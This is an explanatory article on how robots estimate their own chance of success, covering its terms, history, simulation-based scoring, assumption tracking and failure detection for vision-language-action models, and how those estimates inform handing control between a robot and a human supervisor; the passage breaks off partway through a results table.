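# Robot self-assessment of competence as a basis for handing off control

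## What is robot self-assessment, and what does it have to do with who is in control?

In robot self-assessment, a robot estimates how well it can do a particular task in its present situation. The estimate may be a probability of success, a score on some other scale, or a phrase such as "good confidence". Self-assessment matters most when a robot and a person can both drive, because one of them has to be in control at any moment and the better choice can change from one stretch of ground to the next.

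The paper *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a typical case in which a search-and-rescue team is looking for survivors after a disaster. The area is too dangerous to walk into, so the team sends a semi-autonomous ground robot, which a supervisor monitors from a safe distance. The supervisor must use the robot's video and telemetry (the readings it transmits about its own state) to decide whether to let it drive itself or to take manual control. Letting the robot drive itself over ground it cannot handle may wreck it and end the mission, but taking control when the robot could have managed alone ties up the supervisor unnecessarily.

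The supervisor decides with incomplete information. A robot on site may have a clear picture of nearby obstacles but too little bandwidth to send all of it (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*). The supervisor may also know things about the mission that the robot's software does not represent.

Something close to this happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. Plant workers with brief training steered military-grade robots through the damaged buildings by hand, often for many hours and in hazmat suits, even though the robots had various autonomous capabilities. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) attributes this to a lack of trust in the autonomy. The distrust may have been justified, because partly collapsed buildings are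 hard for autonomous systems, and a robot with good software for ordinary corridors could well have failed there.

### The terms

Competence, which some papers call "competency" or "proficiency", is how well a robot can do a given task, in a given situation, to a stated standard. The standard comes from outside the robot. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists users, company policies and professional bodies among the possible sources. The standard is easy to overlook, but changing it can change whether a robot is competent. A robot that usually takes 65 seconds to check a room is not competent at the task if the search team needs it done within 60 seconds, but the same robot in the same room is competent if the team allows 70.

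Machine self-confidence is the score that a self-assessment produces. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes it as a robot's "self-trust" in its ability to accomplish assigned tasks, which is a metaphor for the output of a calculation. The score is not always a probability. In the study by Conlon and colleagues, it ran from −1 to +1, so 0, rather than 0.5, meant an even chance of success. The display converted the score into one of five phrases, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence.

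Operator trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot. Definitions vary here. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may or may not follow from it. An operator can trust the autonomy and still not use it, for want of time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. This complicates measurement. Conlon and colleagues asked participants about their trust in a questionnaire and also computed a "control proportion" from what they did:

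(robot's actions − participant's actions) ÷ (robot's actions + participant's actions)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the value is 0.5. A value of +1 means the robot made every move, and −1 means the person did. The measure has the advantage of recording behavior, but it measures trust only indirectly because it also reflects everything else that affects behavior, such as haste or a liking for the joystick.

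A level of autonomy is how much the robot may do without a human, from manual control to unsupervised operation. Many experiments use only two levels. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems (2023)*, for instance, the operator either steers with a joystick or clicks a location on a map and lets the robot plan and drive the route. A handoff is the transfer of control, or of a single decision, from robot to human or from human to robot.

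### Who may start a handoff

Under human-initiative control, only the operator may change the level of autonomy, as in the search-robot case. Under robot-initiative control, the robot makes the change, and under mixed-initiative control, either may make it.

Who can switch control determines how a self-assessment can affect it. If only the operator can switch, a low score has no effect until the operator notices it, believes it and acts on it. A robot with authority to switch can act on the score whatever the operator thinks of it. With mixed initiative, both can switch, so they can work against each other. Chiou and colleagues tried such a system on a physical robot and found that the operator and the switching software came into conflict over control. Their software relied on an online measure of how well the task was going, which is a cruder signal than a forecast of success because performance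 has to fall before the software can react.

Operators sometimes switch a robot's level of autonomy for reasons that have little to do with competence. In earlier experiments, Chiou and colleagues found that people changed the level when performance dropped or the context called for it, but also tended to return to the level they preferred. So a person who likes to be in control may take over from a robot that is doing well.

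### Before, during and after the task

*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) follows a research call from the US Office of Naval Research in dividing self-assessment by whether it happens before, during or after a task. In its imagined example, a rescuer asks a robot whether it can get into a building by the parking lot, asks for news once it is inside, and asks afterwards how it found its way into a blocked room.

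A priori assessment comes before the task and helps decide who should start it. In Frasca and colleagues' system, the robot stores each action with the conditions it needs and a success probability. For an action it has not yet tried as a whole, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so three steps at 0.9 each give about 0.73. A basic action with no history gets 0.5. This method is simple but somewhat fragile because it treats the steps as independent. In a collapsed building, the dust that spoils one step will probably spoil the next. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the system on a small humanoid robot called Nao as a proof of concept, and they say that conversations like the imagined rescue were not yet attainable.

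In situ assessment takes place during the task. It is the only kind that can prompt a handoff partway through, and it is needed because early estimates can become outdated. If debris falls across a route that was clear at the start, an initial estimate of a 90% chance of success no longer applies. Some in situ methods monitor the robot's health or check whether its design assumptions still hold. These can detect a change, such as a wheel slipping more than usual, without predicting whether the robot will still reach the room, which is what the supervisor needs to know. A new assessment can also favor the robot. If the rubble turns out to be lighter than expected, the supervisor has a reason to hand control back to it.

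In post hoc assessment, the robot evaluates an attempt after it ends. This is too late to help with that attempt, but the robot can correct its stored probabilities based on the outcome and use them in its next a priori estimate.

### Average reliability, success in this situation, and trust

People discussing how good a robot is can easily confuse three quantities. Its average reliability is the share of attempts that succeed over some mix of conditions. Its likely success is the chance that the next attempt succeeds under current conditions. Operator trust depends on what a person believes about one or the other, often without distinguishing them.

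An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose the search robot's mission has 100 legs, 80 over open ground and 20 over rubble. The robot completes 95% of the open legs and 40% of the rubble legs. The operator, driving by remote control with a poor camera view, completes 70% of each type.

| Who drives | Open ground (80 legs) | Rubble (20 legs) | All 100 legs |
|---|---|---|---|
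| Robot throughout | 76 completed | 8 completed | 84 completed |
| Operator throughout | 56 completed | 14 completed | 70 completed |
| Robot on open ground, operator on rubble | 76 completed | 14 completed | 90 completed |

An operator who has watched the robot only on open ground will expect it to succeed about 95% of the time, which is accurate there but badly wrong on the rubble. This leads to over-reliance, where the operator leaves the robot in control on the rubble even though it will fail on most of those legs. An operator who first saw the robot on rubble would tend toward under-reliance, taking control on open ground even though the robot does better there than any human driver.

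Knowing the robot's average success rate more precisely does not help an operator decide where to take over. An operator who knows that the robot completes 84% of its legs and that manual driving completes 70% will sensibly leave the robot in charge everywhere, and complete 84 of 100 legs. Completing the other six requires a person or system that can tell the two kinds of ground apart. Lee and See call this property temporal specificity when describing people's trust. It is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, and low when trust reflects only long-term changes.

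A robot's self-assessment is supposed to supply what such trust lacks, but it is an estimate and can be mistaken in the same ways. Israelsen and colleagues distinguish a robot's perceived competence from its actual competence and compare the gap to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves. The comparison fits in one respect, because a robot that computes its chances from a model of the world will get them wrong wherever the model is wrong, and it is likely to drive badly in those places too. In the example above, a robot that flagged every rubble leg but also wrongly handed over 24 of the 80 open ones would lose six of the open legs and be back at 84.

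### Where the idea came from

Research on trust as a guide to control is the older half of the subject. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which people supervised a simulated pasteurization plant and could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The literature calls the second rating "self-confidence", but it concerns the person and is different from machine self-confidence. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three controllers. Lee and Neville Moray published the work under the same title in 1994.

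Two of the findings apply to the search robot. People decided whether to use automation by comparing the machine with themselves, so an operator who trusts the robot only moderately may still leave it in control because they doubt their own driving. Trust also changed slowly, with the effect of a fault spread over several trials. That is reasonable in a plant where a faulty pump tends to stay faulty, but it is a problem for a supervisor when the robot crosses from open ground to rubble in a few seconds.

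The experiments explained what operators do but did not show that they were right to do it, and the automatic controllers gave no estimate of their own competence that might have corrected them. In 2015, Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues published a paper on representing an autonomous system's self-confidence through "competency boundaries", the limits past which the system can no longer be expected to do its job. They coined the term machine self-confidence and, as Conlon and colleagues recount, designed a "Trust Annunciator Panel" to display it to the operator. But experts assigned the confidence values by hand, in advance, for each scenario the system might meet, as Israelsen and Ahmed note. Such values are least useful in scenarios nobody foresaw, which disaster sites tend to produce. Later work, including a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has the robot compute the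 values from its own models and plans.

In January 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme on the subject called Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML). *DARPA's Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships (2019)*, which announced the programme, noted that autonomous systems could not tell their users in real time when weather or lighting had changed how well they worked. Jiangying Zhou, the programme manager, gave the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car reports that it can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy in such conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other reports 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 attempts.

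Zhou presented this as an informed choice and did not say which car to take. The second car's short record matters less than it seems to, because even if it had made one mistake in 100 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would start at about 94.6%, above the first car's figure. A more serious concern is that those attempts may not have resembled tonight's rain. Both figures also describe only one component of driving, and a car can recognise every pedestrian and still brake too late.

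*DARPA's CAML* page, which now lists the programme as complete, includes "determining the level of autonomy to be granted" among the intended uses, so linking self-assessment to control was part of the programme's aims. According to Israelsen and colleagues, DARPA also wanted evidence that the assessments were good, and asked its contractors for measures of whether a system captured everything that influenced its competence, determined the effect of each influence, predicted its competence accurately and then performed at the level it had stated.

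By then there were two signals for deciding who should drive. An operator's trust can reflect things the robot has no model of, but it lags behind events and depends on which terrain the operator has seen. The robot's self-assessment can be specific to the next ten metres, but it comes from the machine whose competence is in doubt. When the search robot's operator trusts it but the robot reports a low chance of success, or the reverse, should control depend on trust, self-assessment, or some combination?

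## How does a robot that plans with a model estimate its chance of success?

How much a self-assessment should influence control depends on how the robot makes it. Many robots choose their actions using a model of their surroundings and of what their actions usually lead to. Such a robot can use the same model to assess itself, by simulating the task many times before moving and checking how often, and by how much, the results meet the standard for success.

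A common model is the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward or penalty for each step. For the search robot, driving forward over gravel might have a 90% chance of moving it a metre and a 10% chance of leaving it where it was. A program called a solver then works out a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

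Israelsen and colleagues explain their method with the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang hunts it through a road network. Roadside sensors give the truck some idea of where the gang is. A human dispatcher cannot steer the truck but can approve or cancel the run, and the self-assessment is meant to help with that decision. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the method, uses nearly the same problem, except that the vehicle leads a convoy protecting a VIP.

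### The five factors

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, a framework by Israelsen and colleagues, splits competence into five factors because a plan can fail at several points. For example, the robot may misunderstand the request, or it may plan well with a model that does not match the building it is in.

| Factor | Question | Working version in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the robot turn the user's wishes into the right task? | None |
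| Model and data validity | Does the model match the world? | Compare predictions with observations |
| Solver quality | Is the plan about as good as a stronger solver would find? | Compare simulated results of the two solvers |
| Outcome assessment | If the robot follows this plan, will the results meet the standard? | Simulate the task many times |
| Past experience | What do earlier attempts at similar tasks suggest? | None |

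Israelsen and colleagues developed the methods for assessing outcomes and solver quality. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* added the check on the model in 2024. User intent is especially hard to assess because the robot would have to check whether its model includes everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can do this. If the search team wants the robot to stay away from unstable walls but the model leaves out stability, the simulations will not reveal the omission.

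The factors also depend on one another. In one test, the truck got an outcome score of −1, the lowest possible, on a road network where it normally did well. The solver had stopped before finishing its policy, so the simulated truck drove badly. A dispatcher who saw only the −1 would probably have blamed the roads. Israelsen and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the factors side by side, or reporting the lowest one.

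### Outcome assessment

The robot simulates the task from its present situation many times. The runs differ because the model includes chance events such as wheel slip. For each run the robot records a result, such as the time taken, and compares it with a threshold that the user has set. It adds up the margins of the runs that met the standard and, separately, the margins of the runs that missed it. If G is the total good margin and B the total bad margin, the score is:

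(G − B) ÷ (G + B)

The score ranges from −1, when every run misses the standard, to +1, when every run beats it. Israelsen and colleagues' full formula also has a setting for how steeply the score changes near the middle, which they keep at 1 in their examples.

Suppose the search robot has 60 seconds to reach a room, and ten simulated runs take 45, 48, 50, 52, 55, 57, 58, 59, 66 and 80 seconds. Eight runs succeed, with margins of 15, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 seconds, for a total of 56. The other two are 6 and 20 seconds late, for a total of 26. The score is (56 − 26) ÷ (56 + 26), or about 0.37.

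Suppose the slowest run takes 200 seconds instead of 80, perhaps because the robot gets stuck and has to free itself. Eight runs still succeed, but the bad margin rises to 146 and the score falls to −0.45. The table shows this change and the effect of moving the limit.

| Simulated runs | Limit | Runs within limit | Good margin | Bad margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 60 s | 8 of 10 | 56 s | 26 s | 0.37 |
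| Slowest run takes 200 s | 60 s | 8 of 10 | 56 s | 146 s | −0.45 |
| As first given | 70 s | 9 of 10 | 140 s | 10 s | 0.87 |
| As first given | 55 s | 5 of 10 | 25 s | 45 s | −0.29 |

So the score is not a probability of success, and it can be high even when success is no more likely than failure. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a robot is equally likely to beat the standard by 25 points or miss it by 5, and its score is about 0.67. A score of 0 means that the expected gains and losses cancel out. That implies an even chance of success only when the average gain and the average loss are the same size.

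The difference also affects the phrases an operator sees. The event-triggered paper puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and calls 0.6 to 0.75 "good confidence" and 0.25 to 0.4 "bad confidence". On that scale, the scores in the first two rows of the table become 0.68 and 0.28, so one very slow run in ten is enough to change the report from "good" to "bad".

The score is based on a ratio from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments by their gains above a target and their losses below it. The score counts margins because someone choosing between investments, or between drivers, may well care how bad the bad cases are. The robot's total reward would be a poor substitute. Solvers usually work with its average, which hides the spread of results, and designers adjust the rewards freely until the robot behaves as they want.

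But some standards are simple cut-offs. If a survivor has air for 60 seconds, arriving after 80 is as bad as arriving after 200. For such cases, Israelsen and colleagues describe a version that counts successes and failures and ignores the margins. In both of the first two rows it gives (8 − 2) ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.6, which is the 80% success rate converted to a scale from −1 to +1. Another version handles results that have an order but no natural unit, such as "mission lost", "late" and "on time". An operator needs to know which version the display uses, because the same number means different things in each.

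The margin version also gives the same top score to narrow and comfortable successes. If all ten runs finish within a 60-second limit, the score is 1 whether they each take 59 seconds or 20. Ten runs can also miss an occasional failure. A robot that gets stuck one time in ten has about a 35% chance of not getting stuck in any of ten independent simulations, and it would then report complete confidence.

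Israelsen and colleagues could do many more runs with the doughnut truck. They gave the truck 1,000 points for arriving and took away 1,000 if the gang caught it and 100 for each step on the road, so a total above zero meant arriving within about ten steps. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than it got through. The score was below zero even though the policy was the best one possible for that model. A low score can therefore mean that the task is hard for anybody, in which case handing control to a human driver may not improve the result.

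### Checking the plan itself

In a large road network, the truck cannot work out the best policy in time, so it uses an approximate solver that looks a limited number of moves ahead. The solver-quality score compares that solver with a slower one that the designers trust. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, 0 means the truck's solver is much worse, and 2 means it is much better.

The comparison seems to need the slow solver, which the truck has no time to run. Israelsen and colleagues instead run the slow solver in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks and train neural networks to predict how well it would do on other road networks. The truck then compares its own simulated results with the prediction.

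On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which searched 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, only solvers that searched 22 or 28 moves ahead matched a trusted solver set to 25. So a planner that is good enough for one site can do poorly at a larger one, even if the robot is unchanged. A solver that searched only one move ahead scored 0.83 on the larger network and beat those that searched 4 to 19 ahead. Israelsen and colleagues think the solvers in that middle range detected just enough of the danger to delay moving on, and lost points for the delay.

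### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

The event-triggered method updates an early estimate by repeating the simulations. Because the simulations are slow, it repeats them only when the robot's observations stop matching its predictions.

Before it sets off, the robot runs its simulations, reports a score and stores its predicted position at each moment. While driving, it compares its actual position with the stored prediction once a second, using a quantity called the surprise index. This is the total probability the model assigns to all results less likely than the one observed. It is close to 1 when the observation is ordinary and close to 0 when it is very surprising.

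Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 4 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The index is about 0.32 if the robot is actually at 3 metres and about 0.05 if it is at 2 metres. The robot calculates an index for each coordinate of its position and uses the lowest. When the lowest index falls below a threshold the designer chose, the robot adds any obstacles it has seen to its model, simulates the rest of the route and reports a new score.

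In the simulation experiments, the check took about 0.003 seconds and a full reassessment about 46 seconds, since each reassessment required ten runs of a detailed simulator. The robot was supposed to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, and the experimenters did not count assessment time toward that limit. A real search team would have to count it, because the robot would either stand still for those 46 seconds or continue with a score it had reason to doubt.

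The experimenters tested the check in three situations, running each 20 times in simulation and 20 times on a real wheeled robot. In the first, the robot knew about a patch of difficult ground. In the second, it met the same patch without warning, and in the third, something unexpectedly blocked its path. On the real robot, the difficult ground was a set of sandbags and the obstacle was a cardboard box. In both simulation and reality, the surprise index was significantly lower in the two unexpected situations than in the first, so the check responds to errors in the model and not merely to rough ground.

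They also tried seven thresholds in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which reduced the error in the reported score (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75) but took more time (the correlation between threshold and time was 0.86). The "ground truth" was a score from the same simulator, recalculated at every step. The result therefore shows that frequent updates keep the score up to date, but whether an up-to-date score predicts real success depends on how good the simulator is.

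In ten further demonstrations with the real robot, someone put a box in its path that it could not drive around. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The operator steered it past the box with a PlayStation controller and gave control back. The robot then reassessed, reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The operator was Nicholas Conlon, the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked and what would happen. The demonstrations therefore show that the parts work together, but not whether the reports would help an ordinary supervisor make better decisions.

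The robot had also already stopped when the alarm came, because the trigger monitored only position and reacted once the robot had fallen behind its predicted path. A supervisor watching the video would have seen a stationary robot facing a box. The report added the robot's prediction that it would not solve the problem in time by itself, but this is less useful than a warning before the trouble starts. The laboratory was also unusually easy to perceive, because the box carried a printed marker that identified it and ceiling-mounted equipment tracked the robot's position.

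### Tracking assumptions

Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start from the software's assumptions instead of a simulator. A program that steers a robot works only if certain assumptions hold, such as that the camera image is up to date and the wheels turn at the assumed speed. Designers list these assumptions and write a small checker for each one. They also write progress checkers, which measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered and can reveal problems that the listed assumptions don't cover.

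A broken assumption does not always lead to failure, so the robot uses past runs to judge how much the current violations matter. It searches its records for the moments when the checkers gave the most similar readings and looks at how much longer than planned the rest of the task took from there. Its prediction for the present task is:

total time = time used so far + planned remaining time × slowdown factor

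In an invented example, the robot has driven for 100 seconds, the planner expects another 80, and the limit is 220. Four similar moments from past runs have slowdown factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.5. Applying these to the remaining 80 seconds gives predicted totals of 188, 204, 228 and 300 seconds. The robot gives closer matches more weight, in this case 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The two predictions within the limit have a combined weight of 0.7, so the robot reports a 70% chance of success. Unlike the margin score, this number is meant as a probability, but it still has to be tested against real outcomes.

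Cao and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Runs used for training | Runs used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot drives to its charger through a maze | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid with a partly wrong map or rules | 1,650, with at most one error in its assumptions | 1,500, with two errors |
| Real robot arm arranges nine blocks within 300 seconds | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings |

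In the charger task, the experimenters varied camera noise, image distortion, wheel speed and the robot's tendency to drift to one side. Runs with more violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. This supports the basic idea, at least for faults they introduced on purpose.

In all three tasks, the predictions separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did so much earlier in the charger and robot arm tasks, where an overhead camera showed the whole scene. The robot in the grid could sense only its immediate surroundings, so it had to move around before it could discover that its map was wrong. A search robot in a collapsed building is more like the grid robot. Early on, the assumption checkers were more useful than the progress checkers, because a robot can detect a bad camera before it has lost any time.

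The more instructive tests are a few single runs in which conditions changed partway through. When the experimenters added camera noise 60 seconds into the charger task, the prediction based on assumption checkers fell at once, while the one based on progress took a long time to fall. When they removed noise that had been there from the start, the checker-based prediction recovered almost at once, which is useful for deciding when to give control back to a robot.

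In another run, a deliberately damaged wheel made the robot drive in circles when it tried to go straight. The drift was at least twice as strong as any in the training runs. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot went on predicting success for a long time because its nearest past examples were milder cases that had turned out fine. The error came from the step that turned the checkers' readings into a forecast.

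A missing or broken checker causes a different kind of error. For the first minute of one run with the robot arm, a person moved each block away just before the arm could grasp it. The checker for moving objects did not work properly, so the assumption-based prediction remained optimistic. The progress checkers detected within 30 to 40 seconds that the arm was making no progress. Cao and colleagues recommend using both kinds of checker. The combined prediction did reasonably well in most of these runs, but it could not make up for the missing training data in the damaged-wheel case.

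### A simulator, a list or a record of past runs

Outcome assessment needs a simulator but no record of earlier failures, so in principle it can assess a task the robot has never tried. The event-triggered version also needs designers to choose which readings to monitor and how surprising a reading must be to trigger a new assessment. Assumption tracking can run without a simulator while the robot works, but it needs people who know the software well enough to list its assumptions, and enough training runs to include the ways the robot fails.

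Making the list takes a lot of work. For the charger task, Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to make the robot drive and more than 2,700 to make it assess itself. They could have skipped some of this work, because the sensor checkers alone separated successes from failures nearly as well as the full set, but they learned this only after building all the checkers. Designers who assemble a robot from other people's software may not know which assumptions that software depends on.

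Israelsen and colleagues object more fundamentally that a complex robot relies on too many assumptions for anyone to list, and that designers cannot know in advance which will matter. A violation may also be harmless or even lucky, as when the gang's motorcycles break down. Assumption tracking can reasonably account for harmless violations because it learns from past runs how much each pattern of violations reduces performance. To compensate for incomplete lists, it relies on the progress checkers, which work but usually respond late.

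The simulator has the same problem, since its designers also decide what to include. The robot has no warning about what they left out until its observations begin to differ from its predictions. A team searching a collapsed building will have neither an accurate simulator of it nor training runs inside it. A practical system might combine the methods, using simulations to forecast the result and assumption checkers to show when the forecast no longer applies. Cao and colleagues propose investigating this combination.

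### Learning the model from experience

A robot can also learn its simulator from data. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed did this in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* (2022) by training a neural network to predict what will happen when the robot acts. The robot then runs the network forward many times to produce statements such as "80% confidence in reaching the target location within 10 minutes". Such a statement is easier to use than a bare score because it includes the result, the deadline and the probability.

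A learned model adds a source of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the world, such as gusts of wind, and more data will not remove it. The rest comes from the learning process and is largest where the training data contain few examples. A forecast that accounts only for the wind will understate the uncertainty in unfamiliar conditions.

Draper, an engineering organization that worked on this approach with the University of Colorado Boulder, describes an early test in which a simulated drone had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. Before the mission, the drone forecast its detections, data collection and battery life. Separate forecasts like these can be more useful to a supervisor than one overall score, because a drone that will probably get the data but may run out of power needs a different decision from one that the adversary will probably detect.

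Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) moved on to a surveillance mission with several targets in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. They found that outcome assessment could capture changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve the results that mattered most to the mission. A supervisor who is too far away to see the aircraft and has only sensor readings to go by has fewer ways to notice a mistaken forecast than someone watching a robot stop in front of a box.

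## How does a robot run by a neural network detect that it is about to fail?

A planning robot can estimate its chance of success because its designers gave it a model of what its actions lead to, or wrote down the conditions its software depends on. Many newer robots have neither and run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the corn in the pot" into movements. Developers train it on recordings of people operating robots to do tasks, and it learns to produce the movement that a demonstrator would probably make next.

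A neural network that controls a robot does not have to predict what its movements will lead to, so the robot cannot run it forward to check, for example, whether the corn will end up in the pot. The network relies on assumptions, such as where the camera sits, but they are implicit in its weights and nobody wrote them down. π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, has 3.6 billion weights.

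These models also fail often when a task is new. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts typical success rates at 80–90% for tasks in the training data and 30–60% for others. Most earlier failure detectors covered only one task each, which does not help a robot that gets unfamiliar instructions. Its detector, also called SAFE, learns from several tasks and can then monitor others. Later papers use it as a baseline.

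The main methods differ in what they read from the network and in the data they need:

| Method | What it reads | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action probabilities | The probabilities of the chosen movements | Nothing beyond the robot's own network |
| Disagreement | Several plans for the same moment | No recorded failures |
| Distance from familiar data | The network's internal features | The demonstrations used in training |
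| Probe | The network's internal features | Runs labelled as successes or failures |
| Training on outcomes | Action probabilities after retraining | Labelled runs, and permission to change the robot's network |

All of them also need some recorded runs to set the level at which an alarm goes off.

### Action probabilities

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, chooses movements much as a chatbot chooses words. At each moment it picks seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement, and assigns a probability to every token it could have picked. A robot could report the average probability of its chosen tokens as its confidence, with almost no extra computation.

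But this number describes the next movement, while the supervisor needs to know about the task. The probability is high when the demonstrations point clearly to one movement, even if that movement no longer makes sense. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulated runs, OpenVLA missed its grasp and still went on to the placing movement. The probability can also be low when nothing is wrong. If half the demonstrators reached around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, each direction might get about 50%, though either would work.

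Gu and colleagues measured how well different scores separate failed runs from successful ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On new tasks in LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks for robot arms, four ways of summarising OpenVLA's probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best of the four reached 0.69 on another model, π0-FAST, so the signal is sometimes useful.

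Many current models do not provide these probabilities. π0.5 and similar "flow-matching" models gradually turn random noise into a smooth movement, without choosing among separate tokens.

Where token probabilities do exist, averaging them may lose useful detail. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) instead fed four measures of uncertainty for every token of π0-FAST into a small second network, which decides at each step whether the robot should carry on or ask for help. A step is one round of looking, planning a short burst of movement and carrying it out. To train the second network, an expert marked every recorded step in which the robot's movement did not contribute to the task.

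On recordings from a real arm in a toy kitchen, the second network agreed with the expert's marks on 89% of steps. A simple threshold on uncertainty agreed on 48%, partly because Karli and colleagues had set it to miss few failures and it raised many false alarms. Marking every step is slow, so they also trained a version using only the outcome of each run. The two versions asked for help very differently:

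| | Trained on marked steps | Trained on outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per successful run | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Requests per failed run | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| First request in a failed run | Step 5.6 | Step 7.9 |

A supervisor watching one robot near people might prefer the first version, while a supervisor watching twenty robots sort laundry might prefer the second. These figures show when the requests came, but not whether help at that point would have allowed the task to succeed.

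### Disagreement and unfamiliarity

A robot that keeps changing its plan may be about to fail. One way to detect this is to have the network produce, say, ten plans from the same camera image and measure how much they differ. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, methods of this kind gave the best results on new tasks in two of four settings. But producing ten plans took the network π0 about 1.5 times as long as producing one, and the network π0-FAST about 2.2 times as long, which is a serious drawback for a robot that has to react quickly.

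*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs less computation. The robot usually replans before it finishes its current plan, so the end of each plan overlaps with the start of the next. The detector measures the difference between the overlapping parts and divides it by the robot's speed, because a 2 cm mismatch matters more while the robot is slowly inserting a peg than during a quick reach. It then smooths the result, with each new reading making up 10% of the running score. This keeps one sensible change of plan from setting off an alarm, but it also delays the response, since the score needs about seven readings to get halfway to its new level after a sudden change.

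A robot can also fail while moving smoothly, so the detector has a second signal. Seligmann and colleagues recorded the numbers in the network's last layer, its "features", for all the demonstrations used to adapt it to the task. During a run, the detector measures how far the current features lie from their usual values, relative to how much they normally vary. It raises an alarm if either signal crosses its threshold. Neither signal requires examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. The second does require processing the demonstrations first, which took about an hour for one task. After that, the two signals together added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each round of planning.

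On six real-robot tasks, with about 80 runs for each model, comparing plans worked well when the robot moved jerkily. Checking features tended to work better when the robot kept repeating a failed action. Combining the two was among the best three methods in nearly every test. It can still miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or does not follow its instructions, because reaching smoothly for the wrong cup looks much like reaching smoothly for the right one.

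Unfamiliarity is also an ambiguous sign of failure for a robot that is supposed to handle new tasks, since everything about a new task may be unfamiliar. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) used OpenVLA to test a detector based on the same kind of distance. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag) fell from 67% on familiar tasks to 51% on new ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

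### Turning familiarity into a chance of success

*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) converts familiarity into a probability. It gives every moment in the successful demonstrations its own list of random coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the list from the robot's internal features. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a situation that occurs *n* times is the average of its *n* lists. The expected square of each number in that average is 1/*n*, so a situation that occurs once in the demonstrations scores about 1, and one that occurs 100 times scores about 0.01.

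The small network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after a lift. The method then combines the scores so far and uses a two-parameter curve, fitted to runs with known outcomes, to convert the result into a probability of success. The method assumes that a run resembling successful demonstrations is more likely to succeed, so a robot that found a new but effective way to pick up a cup would get too low a score.

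In simulation with π0.5, the method reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a simple statistical model trained directly on outcomes. The results from 151 runs on a real arm are less encouraging. The table gives the average squared error of the forecasts, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The last column, calculated from the success counts, is the error of a forecast that always gives the task's average success rate.

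| Task | Successes | Error of the method | Error of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put the duck in the cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold the towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

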